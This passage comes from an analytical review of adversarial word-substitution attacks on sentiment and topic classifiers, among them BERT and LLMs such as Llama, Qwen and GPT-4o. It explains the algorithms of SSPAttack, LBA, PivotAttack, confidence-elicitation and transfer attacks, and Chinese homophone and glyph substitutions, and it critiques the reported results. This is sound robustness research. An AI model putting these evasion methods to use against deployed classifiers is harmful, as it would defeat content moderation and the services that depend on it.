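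On MR, SSPAttack altered the texts less than TextHoaxer and HLA did, but it succeeded no more often. All three attacks cut BERT's accuracy from 85.0% to 1.0%. SSPAttack changed 10.6% of the words, compared with 11.9% for TextHoaxer and 13.3% for HLA. Its average similarity score was 0.735, compared with 0.671 for TextHoaxer and 0.646 for HLA. The difference in edits was smaller on Google Cloud's commercial classifier, where SSPAttack changed 7.7% of the words and TextHoaxer 8.1%. That test used 100 MR sentences of at least 20 words, with 750 queries per text.

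HQA-Attack also changes the second stage. Earlier attacks calculate once how much restoring each word would improve the similarity, then restore words in that order. Each restoration changes the text and can make the order out of date, so HQA-Attack recalculates it after every restored word.

In the last stage, it samples a few synonyms for a position and keeps the one that gives the highest sentence similarity while the label stays wrong. This is the transition word, with vector v. The attack then samples k synonyms of the transition word, with vectors v₁ to vₖ, and computes how much each would raise or lower the similarity score. Write Δⱼ for that change. The direction in which to look for a better word is

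u = Σ αⱼ(vⱼ − v), where αⱼ = Δⱼ / (|Δ₁| + … + |Δₖ|)

If one synonym raises the similarity by 0.04 and another lowers it by 0.02, their weights are 0.67 and −0.33, so the direction points towards the first word and away from the second. Finding this direction takes no queries, because it depends only on the sentence encoder. The attack then queries the victim to find a synonym that lies in roughly that direction and keeps the label wrong.

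SSPAttack tends to work first on substitutes that are far from the original words, while HQA-Attack usually starts with those that are already close.

### LBA: sampling edits instead of fixing them one by one

*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that all these attacks are too greedy. Once an attack has restored a word, it rarely returns to that position, so it can miss a better combination of edits. LBA can instead return to any position where the starting text differs from the original and edit it again.

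Its search imitates Metropolis-Hastings sampling, which draws samples from a distribution too complicated to sample directly. The method proposes a random change to the current sample, then accepts or rejects it based on how probable the new sample is relative to the current one. It sometimes accepts a less probable sample, which helps it explore.

LBA proposes a change by picking one of the open positions at random and inserting a random synonym. It then calculates

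acceptance = min(1, [π(new) × g(current | new)] / [π(current) × g(new | current)])

and accepts the new text if this exceeds a random number between 0 and a preset limit β. It queries the victim only after accepting the text, so rejected proposals cost no queries. If the accepted text has a wrong label, LBA restores any original words it can and records the result.

The target function π is the product of two parts. One is the quality of the text:

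quality = 0.25 × similarity + 0.50 × reduction in perturbation rate + 0.15 × grammar + 0.10 × perplexity term

The reduction is relative to the starting text. The grammar term is 1 if the new text has no more errors than the current one, and 0 otherwise. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under GPT-2, an early language model. The perplexity term as printed increases as the text becomes less fluent, so it is probably a misprint.

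The other part uses what the attack has learned about the victim. If f(j) is the number of times position j has appeared among the changes that produced a wrong label, the position's weight is

e^(f(j)) / (e^(f(1)) + … + e^(f(n)))

One extra flip multiplies a position's weight by about 2.7. Suppose the new text and the current one are equal in quality and similarity, but the latest change is at a position with one fewer flip. The acceptance value is then 1/2.7, or 0.37, and with β = 1, LBA would query the new text 37% of the time. LBA thus builds a rough importance ranking of positions from labels alone.

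In true Metropolis-Hastings sampling, g is the probability of proposing one sample from the other. LBA proposes synonyms at random but calculates g from similarity scores, so the standard proof that the samples will follow the target distribution doesn't apply, and the support for LBA comes from its results.

Guo and colleagues set three query budgets for each dataset, based on the number of queries TextFooler needs, and attacked 500 texts per dataset. The budgets include the queries spent on the first flip. These are the perturbation rates for BERT on MR:

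| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 150 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 30.95% | 27.17% | 24.14% |
| TextHoaxer | 21.56% | 16.91% | 15.76% |
| LeapAttack | 23.63% | 16.96% | 14.66% |
| HQA-Attack | 25.15% | 16.23% | 14.42% |
| LBA | 14.03% | 12.41% | 12.05% |
| Success rate, all five | 90.66% | 93.57% | 94.61% |

All five attacks have the same success rate because they share the same first stage. With 50 queries, HLA changes about six words in a 20-word sentence, and LBA changes about three. The older attacks catch up as the query budget grows. HQA-Attack does worse than TextHoaxer and LeapAttack at 50 queries but better than both at 150, so their ranking depends on the budget.

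TextFooler, which uses confidence scores, succeeded on only 13.7% of the texts at 50 queries and 73.2% at 150. It has to rank the words before it replaces any, while random replacement may flip the label within a few queries. The label-only attacks can succeed sooner, but they change more words. Even at 150 queries, HLA changed 24.1% of the words, compared with TextFooler's 14.9%.

LBA's advantage is larger on long texts. With 200 queries per Yelp review, it changed 8.2% of the words, or about 12, while TextHoaxer, the next best, changed 17.2%, or about 26. The advantage nearly disappears when the victim model is easy to fool and the attack is allowed many queries. Against WordLSTM on IMDB with 1,000 queries, LBA changed 1.9% of the words and HQA-Attack 2.2%, a difference of less than one word per review.

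Guo and colleagues also tested the two parts of the target function separately. Against BERT on MR, the perturbation rate was 16.6% with quality alone and 19.6% with the flip history alone. They label this a 100-query test, but the full attack's figures match those for 50 queries. If 50 is correct, LBA would have a lower perturbation rate than TextHoaxer's 21.6% even without the flip history, which would account for only about a third of LBA's lead.

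The results also depend on the quality of the synonyms, because sampling can find a better combination of edits but can't improve the synonyms themselves. To flip Llama 2's label for a restaurant review, for example, LBA changed "top notch" to "top buttocks" and "prompt" to "expeditious".

### PivotAttack: starting from the original text

PivotAttack never makes the heavily edited starting text. Liang and colleagues begin with the original and look for a pivot set, a small group of words that holds the prediction in place. Their measure of a set S is its retention precision:

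p(S) = the probability that the label stays the same when S is intact and other words are masked at random

Masking here means replacing a word with an "unknown word" token. The attack looks for the smallest set with a retention precision of at least 0.85.

In one MR example, the text is "shaping one great character interaction throughline". The attack tests each word as a possible pivot set, and "great" has the highest retention precision. But keeping "great" alone doesn't preserve the label often enough, so the attack adds "character". Together the two words pass the threshold, and they become the words to replace.

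Each query reveals only whether one randomly masked text kept its label, so estimating p(S) well takes many queries. The attack treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, which is the problem of dividing a limited number of trials between options with unknown payoffs. Each candidate set is an option, and each query is a trial. An algorithm called KL-LUCB maintains a range of plausible values for every set. If a set has kept the label in a share p of its N trials, the range includes every value q for which

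p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) < β/N

where β sets how cautious the range is. More trials narrow the range. The algorithm concentrates on the sets near the threshold, querying the weakest set above it and the strongest set below it until it can separate them.

With a budget of 100 queries, the search for pivot words may use up to 80. Before the search, the attack tests five masked texts to screen out originals whose label seems too stable to flip. It then replaces the pivot words with counter-fitted neighbours, choosing the replacement that keeps the text most similar to the original. If this doesn't flip the label, the attack moves on to the words that were closest to being chosen as pivot words. The limit on the perturbation rate tightens towards 10% as queries run out.

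KL-LUCB has a mathematical guarantee, but Liang and colleagues' settings make it almost meaningless. With δ = 0.85 and ε = 0.9, the guarantee is only that, with a probability of at least 15%, the chosen set's retention precision is within 0.9 of the best available, which would be true of nearly any set.

The logic also has a gap, because replacing a word that is enough to preserve a label does not always change that label. In "a great cast and a wonderful script", either "great" or "wonderful" might be enough to keep the label positive, so replacing only one of them may not change it.

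The evidence for pivot words is therefore experimental, and it shows a moderate benefit. With 100 queries against WordLSTM, PivotAttack succeeded on 50.6% of MR texts and 16.8% of Yelp texts. When a random set replaced the pivot set, it succeeded on 46% and 13.7%. In a separate test with 300 queries, removing the bandit refinement lowered success on MR from 49.8% to 46.3%.

PivotAttack's chosen words make more sense to a reader than LimeAttack's. For a review that begins "it's hard to resist his enthusiasm", PivotAttack picked "hard" and "resist". LimeAttack, which uses a simple local model of the victim to estimate each word's importance separately, picked "even" and "it".

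Against BERT on MR with 100 queries, PivotAttack succeeded 47.5% of the time and changed 5.9% of the words, while LeapAttack succeeded 37.6% of the time and changed 5.0%. In Guo and colleagues' test, with the same dataset, architecture and query limit, LeapAttack succeeded 93.6% of the time but changed 17.0% of the words. The limit on edits is the most likely reason for such a large gap, though the two papers may have used different copies of BERT.

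Different attacks also succeed on different texts, which is why Chen and colleagues run several label-only attacks in sequence.

### Asking a language model how confident it is

A large language model that returns only text can still state how confident it is. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) uses these statements to make a label-only attack work much like a score-based one.

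They first ask the model for several guesses at the label, 20 for sentiment and news texts. A second prompt asks it to rate its confidence in each guess, from "Highest" to "Lowest". Each rating adds between 5 points and 1 point to the guessed label. The score for a label is then its share of the total:

score for label c = points for c / points for all labels

The attack picks up to five words at random, tries synonyms for each, and keeps a replacement if the score for the correct label falls. One review calls a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women", and Llama 3 labels it positive, with a score of 0.13 for "negative". Changing "refreshingly" to "blithely" raises that score to 0.33, but the label remains positive. Changing "look" to "heed" then raises it to 0.78, and the label changes to negative. An attacker who saw only labels would have had no reason to keep "blithely", because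 that edit didn't change the label.

Formento and colleagues tested their attack on Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). On SST-2, it succeeded 19.7% of the time against Llama 3, compared with 9.7% for SSPAttack and 8.4% for TextHoaxer. On AG News, the rates were 30.7%, 26.7% and 19.4%. Their attack had the highest success rate in all three tests against Mistral, although on SST-2 it led TextHoaxer by less than two percentage points.

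When the new attack succeeded against Llama 3 on SST-2, it took an average of 26 queries, compared with 83 for SSPAttack and 171 for TextHoaxer. But averaged over all attempts, SSPAttack used 11 queries and the new attack used 22. Query counts also don't include the work of producing and rating 20 guesses. The whole SST-2 run took 17.5 hours with the new attack and 6.5 with TextHoaxer.

For this to work, the stated confidence has to be informative. On SST-2, Llama 3's confidence separated the two classes well, with an AUROC of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, the AUROC was only 0.66. The attack's success rate against Llama 3 was still highest on StrategyQA, at 45.7%. The model initially answered only 60% of those questions correctly, so many of its correct answers may have been easy to overturn.

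The method works only if the attacker can write the prompt and read the full reply. It would fail against an application that uses a language model internally and shows only a label.

### Preparing the attack on other models

A transfer attack searches for word substitutions on surrogate models, where the attacker can see confidence scores and run as many queries as needed. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses four surrogates at a time. To attack BERT, for example, it uses ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a convolutional network.

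For a text X with correct label y, SEP-Attack combines the surrogates into one score:

score = Σ wₙ × (confidence of model n in y − its highest confidence in any other label)

A low score means the surrogates predict a wrong label or are close to doing so. The attacker can't know which surrogate most resembles the victim, so the attack uses four sets of weights w. It chooses them with a determinantal point process, a sampling method that tends to pick items that differ from one another.

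For each set of weights, the attack ranks words by the effect of deleting them and replaces the important ones until about 20% of the text has changed. It then undoes the least useful changes until the perturbation rate is at most 15%. Going over the limit first lets it correct mistakes in the ranking. Ten rounds for each of the four sets of weights produce up to 40 edited texts.

In its last step, SEP-Attack chooses which ten texts to try on the victim. A text may fool the surrogates only because of one particular combination of words, so SEP-Attack swaps a few of the replacements for close synonyms and recalculates the score. Texts that still fool the surrogates after these swaps are more likely to fool another model.

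SEP-Attack had ten tries at the victim, while attacks that search by querying it had 100 queries. These are the success rates against BERT:

| Attack | Tries or queries | MR | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 100 | 47.1% | 18.8% | 14.8% | 7.1% |
| LeapAttack | 100 | 63.1% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 26.1% |
| HQA-Attack | 100 | 61.4% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| TextFooler on surrogates | 10 | 19.1% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 37.4% |
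| SEP-Attack | 10 | 70.2% | 58.8% | 93.0% | 99.1% |

The comparison with TextFooler is unfair on long texts. An average Yelp or IMDB text has more than 100 words, so TextFooler uses its whole query budget ranking the words and never replaces any. SEP-Attack ranks words on the surrogates, where queries don't count toward the budget. The comparison with TextFooler on surrogates is fairer, and SEP-Attack still leads by a large margin.

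The 15% limit is also generous for long texts, since it allows 32 changes in an average IMDB review. Liu and colleagues measure the attacks only by success rate, so it is unclear how many words SEP-Attack usually changes. In one of their IMDB examples, "an engaging story" becomes "an implicate story" and "good performances" becomes "adequate performances", and several other words change too.

Most of the gain seems to come from the extra edits. On AG News, raising the temporary limit from 17.5% to 20% increased the success rate from 50.2% to 58.8%. Using random weights lowered it only to 57.3%, and skipping the final selection step lowered it to 58.4%. In the same test, the reported success rate for the full attack on Yelp is 99.1%, which conflicts with the 93.0% in the main results and matches the figure for IMDB.

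The surrogates and BERT were all classifiers for the same dataset, which probably helped the attack transfer. Commercial services are a harder test. On 100 Yelp reviews, SEP-Attack succeeded 75.3% of the time against Google Cloud, compared with 37.1% for HQA-Attack. Its lead was much smaller against Alibaba Cloud, where it succeeded 64.1% of the time, compared with 59.8% for LeapAttack. Texts produced with the same surrogates made GPT-3.5 misclassify 64.4% of Yelp reviews but only 32.3% of AG News items.

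How well an attack transfers depends heavily on the task. With its single try, Q-FAKER succeeded on 54.6% of texts in one dataset of sensitive information but only 0.7% of emails in the Enron spam-detection dataset. The attacks that Na and colleagues compared it with succeeded on at most 0.2% of the Enron emails when limited to ten queries.

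## How far do sentiment classifiers fall, and does the architecture matter?

In 2019, Jin and colleagues used TextFooler, with no limit on queries or edits, to cut the accuracy of three kinds of sentiment classifier from between 78% and 97% to below 14%. BERT, then the state of the art, lost nearly as much accuracy as the older networks. Later studies have kept attacking the same models on the same datasets.

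| Dataset | Victim | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | WordCNN | 78.0% | 2.8% | 14.3% | 123 |
| MR | WordLSTM | 80.7% | 3.1% | 14.9% | 126 |
| MR | BERT | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Yelp | WordCNN | 93.8% | 1.1% | 8.3% | 487 |
| Yelp | WordLSTM | 96.0% | 2.1% | 10.6% | 629 |
| Yelp | BERT | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB | WordCNN | 89.2% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 524 |
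| IMDB | WordLSTM | 89.8% | 0.3% | 5.1% | 666 |
| IMDB | BERT | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |

BERT resisted TextFooler somewhat better than WordCNN and WordLSTM did. The attack succeeded against BERT 85–93% of the time, compared with 96–100% for the other two, and needed more edits and queries against it on every dataset. TextFooler made many edits to fool BERT, changing about 21 words in an average Yelp review and about three in an MR sentence, where a 10% edit cap would allow only two.

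The architecture also affects which edits work. Jin and colleagues tested each classifier on the edited IMDB reviews that had fooled the others. BERT correctly labelled 90.2% of the reviews that had fooled WordCNN, almost the same as its accuracy on unedited reviews, and WordCNN correctly labelled 84.1% of those that had fooled BERT. Most of the edits therefore exploited a weakness specific to one classifier, although TextFooler found such weaknesses in all three.

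### The same comparison with 100 queries

Success rates are much lower when the attacker has few queries and sees only labels. Liang and colleagues ran PivotAttack against eight victim models with a limit of 100 queries and a cap on edits that tightens towards 10%.

| Victim | Accuracy before, Yelp | Success, Yelp | Accuracy before, MR | Success, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN | 93.6% | 12.9% | 76.5% | 51.5% |
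| WordLSTM | 94.6% | 16.8% | 78.0% | 50.6% |
| BERT | 96.5% | 9.7% | 85.0% | 47.5% |
| DistilBERT | 96.3% | 8.6% | 97.6% | 33.5% |
| ALBERT | 93.2% | 11.7% | 93.0% | 39.4% |
| Gemma 3, zero-shot | 81.7% | 39.8% | 71.5% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | 89.0% | 16.1% | 79.7% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 98.3% | 3.9% | 97.0% | 32.1% |

Starting the cap above 10% adds little to these success rates. When Liang and colleagues held the cap at 10%, success against WordLSTM fell to 14.4% on Yelp and 47.2% on MR.

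Gemma 3 was the easiest model to attack on both datasets. On Yelp, successful attacks changed an average of 0.6% of the words, or about one word per review. Gemma 3 also made the most mistakes before the attack. If the success rate counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, Gemma 3 would still classify about 49% of the Yelp reviews correctly afterward, and the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 about 94%.

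Some of the other differences are small enough that they could have arisen by chance. On MR, PivotAttack flipped WordLSTM's predictions about three percentage points more often than BERT's, with each rate based on roughly 800 correctly classified sentences.

DistilBERT's accuracy on MR is suspiciously high, so its apparent robustness there, much greater than BERT's, may be misleading. It classified 97.6% of the sentences correctly, compared with BERT's 85.0%, despite having half as many layers. Training on some of the test sentences could explain this, since MR and SST-2 both draw on film-review sentences collected by the same researchers, and the training data for one may include test sentences from the other. On SST-2, BERT and DistilBERT both had an accuracy of 98.6%, and PivotAttack flipped their predictions at similar rates, 30.6% and 32.4%. Halving the number of layers therefore seems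 to have made little difference.

### Does fine-tuning protect a language model?

In the table above, fine-tuning seems to protect Qwen2.5, cutting PivotAttack's success rate on Yelp from 16.1% to 3.9%. Chen and colleagues found the opposite with 1,000 queries, a fixed edit cap of 10% and a minimum similarity score of 0.9. OASIS, their sequence of three label-only attacks, changed the fine-tuned model's label on 64.2% of Yelp reviews and the zero-shot model's on 40.1%.

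Both studies also tested five older attacks on Yelp. LimeAttack and VIWHard first estimate which words matter to the victim model's prediction, while the other three flip the label and then repair the text.

| Attack | Zero-shot, 100 queries | Fine-tuned, 100 queries | Zero-shot, 1,000 queries | Fine-tuned, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimeAttack | 13.5% | 3.7% | 38.3% | 16.2% |
| VIWHard | 14.1% | 2.9% | 36.1% | 10.4% |
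| LeapAttack | 13.9% | 3.4% | 32.2% | 58.8% |
| TextHacker | 14.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% | 32.0% |
| TextHoaxer | 12.5% | 3.2% | 9.5% | 42.4% |

With 100 queries, every attack flipped the zero-shot model more often than the fine-tuned one. With 1,000, LimeAttack and VIWHard still did, but the other three flipped the fine-tuned model more often. Which model is flipped more often therefore depends on the kind of attack as well as the query budget. OASIS combines both kinds, and its totals are only slightly higher than VIWHard's 36.1% against the zero-shot model and the 61.3% that HQA-Attack achieved alone against the fine-tuned model.

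The number of edits may be one reason for the reversal. OASIS changed 2.1% of the words (about three in an average review) when it flipped the zero-shot model and 4.7% (about six) when it flipped the fine-tuned one. An attack may need more queries to find six replacements that work than to find three. If so, a small query budget would protect the fine-tuned model, but a larger one would not.

That can't be the whole explanation, because some of the zero-shot success rates fell when the budget rose. TextHoaxer's dropped from 12.5% to 9.5% on Yelp, and TextHacker's dropped from 93.1% to 14.2% on Yahoo. Ten times as many queries shouldn't make an attack less successful against the same victim. The similarity threshold probably rejected few Yelp texts, since every attack Liang and colleagues measured against BERT had an average similarity score above 0.99 on Yelp. The two studies may have used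 different prompts or samples, or counted successes differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the budget.

The reversal also doesn't hold on every dataset. OASIS flipped the zero-shot model more often than the fine-tuned one on SST-2 (48.7% vs. 42.0%) and AG News (60.4% vs. 41.2%), but less often on Yahoo (51.5% vs. 56.5%). Its average success rate over the four datasets was 50% on the zero-shot model and 51% on the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning made Qwen2.5 more accurate and harder to flip with 100 queries, but didn't consistently protect it against an attacker with 1,000.

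In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) compared ten pairs of classifiers from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In each pair, a developer had made the second classifier by fine-tuning the first again for a new purpose. The attack success rate was higher against the second classifier in all eight pairs with a BERT-type architecture, by an average of about 17 percentage points. It was lower in both pairs based on Electra, another pre-trained model.

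This is weak evidence that further fine-tuning harms robustness. Qin and colleagues combined word substitution with character and sentence attacks, and they tested every classifier on English film and product reviews, regardless of its intended task. The two largest increases, both over 30 points, came from a detector of harassment in Spanish tweets and a classifier of environmental, social and governance topics in financial text. Neither was built to judge the sentiment of English reviews, so label changes on edited reviews are little evidence of how robust either classifier is at its own task.

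### Larger models and other model families

Guo and colleagues attacked larger language models with LBA, their sampling attack. They allowed 50 queries on MR and 200 on Yelp but did not limit edits, so their success rates aren't comparable with PivotAttack's or OASIS's.

| Victim | Success, MR | Words changed, MR | Success, Yelp | Words changed, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7% | 14.0% | 97.1% | 8.2% |
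| LLaMA 2 (7 billion parameters) | 89.6% | 14.9% | 63.1% | 12.9% |
| Vicuna (7 billion) | over 90% | 11.4% | 74.7% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o variant | 71.7% | 19.8% | 50.7% | 22.3% |

The GPT-4o variant was the hardest to flip. LBA's successful attacks on it changed an average of 22.3% of the words in Yelp reviews, or about 34 in a 152-word review. The other label-only attacks changed more than 31%. Many of these successes would count as failures under a 10% edit cap. The model's identity is also unclear, because Guo and colleagues list it as GPT-4o-mini-tts, OpenAI's name for a text-to-speech model.

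Random variation in a language model's answers may also inflate attack success rates. In *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance*, Ouyang, MaungMaung and colleagues (2024) report that ChatGPT can answer the same prompt differently even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness. If a review is a borderline case, one of 200 queries may return the wrong label by chance, and the attack would count this as a success. Resubmitting the unedited review 200 times would show how often that happens.

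Ouyang and colleagues found that ChatGPT was generally robust to small edits when it classified sentiment, but less so to synonym replacement. With the same settings and Amazon reviews, it was also worse at recognising neutral reviews in December 2023 than in June.

Results for language models also go out of date as newer models replace the ones tested. Even the 2026 comparisons by Liang, Guo, Chen and their colleagues used models such as Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o, which are generations behind those in use at the end of that year.

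The most systematic test of model size is *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned three families of open models at several sizes and attacked them by replacing words. The attack was white-box, so its success rates don't show what a black-box attacker could achieve.

On IMDB, attacks usually succeeded less often against larger models. The success rate fell from 84.9% for a T5 model with 60 million parameters to 64.4% for one with 3 billion. For OPT, it fell from 23.0% for the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, to 15.0% for the largest, with 13 billion. The rates for the two Llama models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, were nearly equal at 13.5% and 13.0%. The pattern was less regular on SST-2. Success against T5 rose from 73.0% at 60 million parameters to 94.0% at 770 million, then fell to 76.7% at 11 billion.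 OPT became more robust up to 6.7 billion parameters, but its 13-billion model was the least robust in the family.

Model family made a larger difference than size. On IMDB, T5 with 3 billion parameters and OPT with 2.7 billion were both about 92% accurate, but the attack succeeded 64.4% of the time against T5 and 16.8% against OPT. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture. T5 has one network that reads the text and another that writes the answer, while OPT and Llama use a single network for both.

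Their own results on AG News count against a general explanation of this kind, because the attack succeeded about equally often against the same two models, at 21.0% for T5 and 23.4% for OPT. On IMDB, the attack also replaced more words in T5's reviews (14.1%) than in OPT's (4.0%). The attack's low success rate against OPT there may therefore partly reflect too few changes rather than the model's robustness.

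Yang and colleagues also varied how the models were trained and how they gave their answers, again on IMDB. LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added parameters, made almost no difference, and storing the parameters at lower precision made little. Flan-T5, which was further trained on instructions for many tasks, was easier to flip than plain T5 at 60 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters, but harder at 220 million. Adding a separate output layer for the two labels raised the success rate against the smallest OPT model from 23.0% to 31.5%, but changed it by less than two percentage points for models with at least 1.3 billion parameters.

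### Pre-training, text length or confidence?

Pre-training, the obvious explanation for BERT's advantage over WordCNN and WordLSTM, seems to increase the number of edits an attack needs more reliably than it lowers the success rate. In Guo and colleagues' IMDB test with 400 queries, LBA changed about nine words per review to flip BERT, four for WordLSTM and five for WordCNN. The success rates were closer together, at 87% for BERT, 99% for WordLSTM and nearly 100% for WordCNN. But pre-training didn't always help. On SST-2 with 100 queries, PivotAttack flipped the pre-trained ALBERT 51.1% of the time and WordLSTM 37.8%. Gemma 3, also pre-trained, was the easiest model to flip in the same comparison.

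Whether longer texts are safer depends on the query budget. A small budget protects them, but a cap on the percentage of words changed allows more edits in them. TextHoaxer's results against WordLSTM show both effects. With 100 queries, the attack succeeded on 9.5% of Yelp reviews and 29.2% of the shorter SST-2 sentences. With 1,000 queries, it succeeded on 79.1% of the Yelp reviews and 25.6% of the SST-2 sentences.

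The third explanation is the classifier's margin, the gap between its confidence in the correct label and its highest confidence in any other. A small margin leaves less for the attack to overcome. With two labels, one can express the confidence p in the correct label as log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The label flips when the log-odds of the correct label fall below zero. Suppose each replacement lowers them by 0.5. A review that the classifier labels correctly with 60% confidence starts at 0.41, so one replacement is enough. A review with 99% confidence starts at 4.60 and needs ten. A 10% edit cap allows ten replacements in a Yelp review of average length but not in an MR sentence. The same high confidence could therefore block the attack on the MR sentence but only increase the number of replacements needed for the Yelp review.

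This would explain much of the pattern with fine-tuning, which trains a model to put more confidence in the correct label and so should widen its margin on many texts. An attacker would then need more edits and queries, as the results for the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 suggest.

The support for this explanation is indirect because it uses accuracy as a stand-in for confidence. Jin and colleagues observed that more accurate classifiers were generally harder to attack. Liang and colleagues' eight victim models show the same pattern. On MR, ranking them by original accuracy gives almost the same order as ranking them by resistance to PivotAttack, with a rank correlation of 0.95. On Yelp, the correlation is 0.81. But accuracy can't explain the results for T5 and OPT on IMDB, where attack success rates differed by almost 48 points even though the two models were equally accurate. Comparing victims on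 texts they classify with equal confidence would test more directly whether the architecture itself matters.

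## How are words replaced in Chinese, and how do Chinese sentiment classifiers respond?

The attacks described so far start from a list of words, and in English, spaces show where each word begins and ends. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a program called a segmenter has to find these boundaries before an attack can rank or replace words. Most of the attacks below use the segmenter Jieba.

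A Chinese word typically has two to four characters, and most characters have a meaning of their own. For example, 手机 (shǒujī, "mobile phone") consists of 手 ("hand") and 机 ("machine"). Many characters share a sound. Pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters, records a character's sound and tone. Characters also share components, such as 几, which is the right half of both 机 and 肌 ("muscle"). Many characters have both a simplified form, standard in mainland China, and a traditional form, standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

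Each of these features gives an attacker a way to replace 手机:

| Kind of replacement | 手机 becomes | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 电话 | A different word, "telephone" |
| Homophone | 手鸡 | 鸡 ("chicken") also has the sound jī |
| Similar shape | 毛机 | 毛 ("hair") looks like 手 |
| Similar sound and shape | 手肌 | 肌 has the sound jī and contains 几 |
| Split character | 手木几 | The two halves of 机 stand apart |
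| Traditional form | 手機 | 機 is the traditional form of 机 |
| Pinyin | shouji | Latin letters take the place of characters |
| Shuffle | 机手 | The two characters trade places |

Only the synonym works like English word substitution. The homophone looks like a common typing mistake, because most people type Chinese by entering pinyin and picking a character from a list. Readers are therefore used to working out the intended word. English misspellings have a similar effect, but "acheive" is not a word, whereas 鸡 is an ordinary character whose meaning the classifier has learned.

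The measured size of a one-character edit also depends on whether characters or words are counted, and on how the sentence is segmented. The sentence 我的手机会响 ("my phone will ring") has six characters and five words: 我 / 的 / 手机 / 会 / 响. Suppose an attack replaces 手 with 首, which is also pronounced shǒu and means "first". This changes one of the six characters, or 17%. If the word boundaries stay the same, it changes one of the five words, or 20%, although half of 手机 remains. But a segmenter may now split the sentence into 我 / 的 / 首 / 机会 / 响, because 机会 means "opportunity". Two of the five words then differ, or 40%. A word-based classifier then loses both "phone" and "will", while a character-based one, such as the usual Chinese BERT, still receives five of the six original characters.

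### Homophones, traditional forms and Argot

Of two early attacks, WordHandling (2019) replaces important words with homophones, and CWordAttacker (2020) uses traditional characters and pinyin. In *Character-level Adversarial Samples Generation Approach for Chinese Text Classification* (2023), Zhang, Wu and colleagues ran both against 11 sentiment classifiers, including an LSTM, a convolutional network and a support vector machine.

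Neither attack lowered accuracy much. On hotel reviews, accuracy fell by 4 to 9 percentage points under WordHandling and by 3 to 9 under CWordAttacker. WordHandling lowered the LSTM's accuracy from 83.2% to 76.3%, a success rate of about 8%, and CWordAttacker lowered it to 74.3%, a success rate of about 11%. On posts from Weibo, a Chinese microblog, the largest falls were 17 points under WordHandling and 14 under CWordAttacker. Zhang, Wu and colleagues measured the edits by a distance between texts, so these results don't show what share of the characters changed.

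CWordAttacker did better in a later test, reported in *Multimodal adversarial example generation method for Chinese text classification* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Against BERT, it succeeded on 32.7% of shopping reviews with a perturbation rate of 17.4%, and on 36.2% of hotel reviews with a rate of 15.4%.

*Argot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) deletes words to rank their importance, then tries five kinds of edit on each important word: a synonym, shuffled characters, a split character, a similar-looking replacement and a similar-sounding one. If no edit flips the label, it keeps the best edited text and starts another round.

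The sound edits include swaps between near-homophones that many speakers mix up, such as syllables ending in -n and -ng or starting with z and zh. To find characters that look similar, Argot breaks a character into its components, then swaps, removes or adds one. If the result is a real character, a neural network compares images of the two. In one example, Argot changes 很不错 ("very good") to 狠不错, and a convolutional classifier relabels the review as negative. The new character, 狠 ("ruthless"), looks like 很 and sounds the same.

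The 2020 tests used hotel, book and electronics reviews averaging about 80 characters. In *Automatic Generation of Adversarial Readable Chinese Texts*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended the tests to pre-trained models, apparently using the same reviews.

| Victim | Accuracy before | Success | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, character-based | 89% | 93.7% | 14% |
| CNN, word-based | 90% | 98.3% | 9% |
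| LSTM, character-based | 90% | 99.7% | 13% |
| LSTM, word-based | 90% | 99.1% | 9% |
| BERT | 94.7% | 81.5% | 37% |
| RoBERTa | 94.7% | 78.1% | 39% |
| ChineseBERT | 94.9% | 77.0% | 39% |

The success rates support the conclusion by Liu, Zhang and colleagues that pre-training makes classifiers only slightly more robust, but the number of edits suggests a larger gain. In an 80-character review, Argot changed about seven characters to fool a word-based network and about 30 to fool BERT. Few of the successful attacks on BERT would probably succeed under a 10% edit cap.

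Argot flipped the character-based LSTM's predictions slightly more often than the word-based LSTM's, but it had to change more characters to do so. Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a changed character often disrupts word segmentation and leaves a word-based model with a word it has never seen, while a character-based model still has the rest of the word.

To check readability, Zhang, Liu and colleagues showed 50 of Argot's texts to 25 native speakers. They report that 84% of the volunteers found the texts readable and 91% gave them the original label. But the volunteers saw each original beside its edited version, which makes a wrong character much easier to decode. The study also predates the attacks on BERT, so its results can't be applied to texts in which more than a third of the characters have changed.

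### Two attacks that need more than a text box

Some characters have more than one reading. For example, 长 is cháng when it means "long" and zhǎng when it means "grow". Zhang, Wu and colleagues base their attack, PGAS, on such characters. PGAS gives each reading its own vector, then replaces one reading's vector with another's in the classifier's input.

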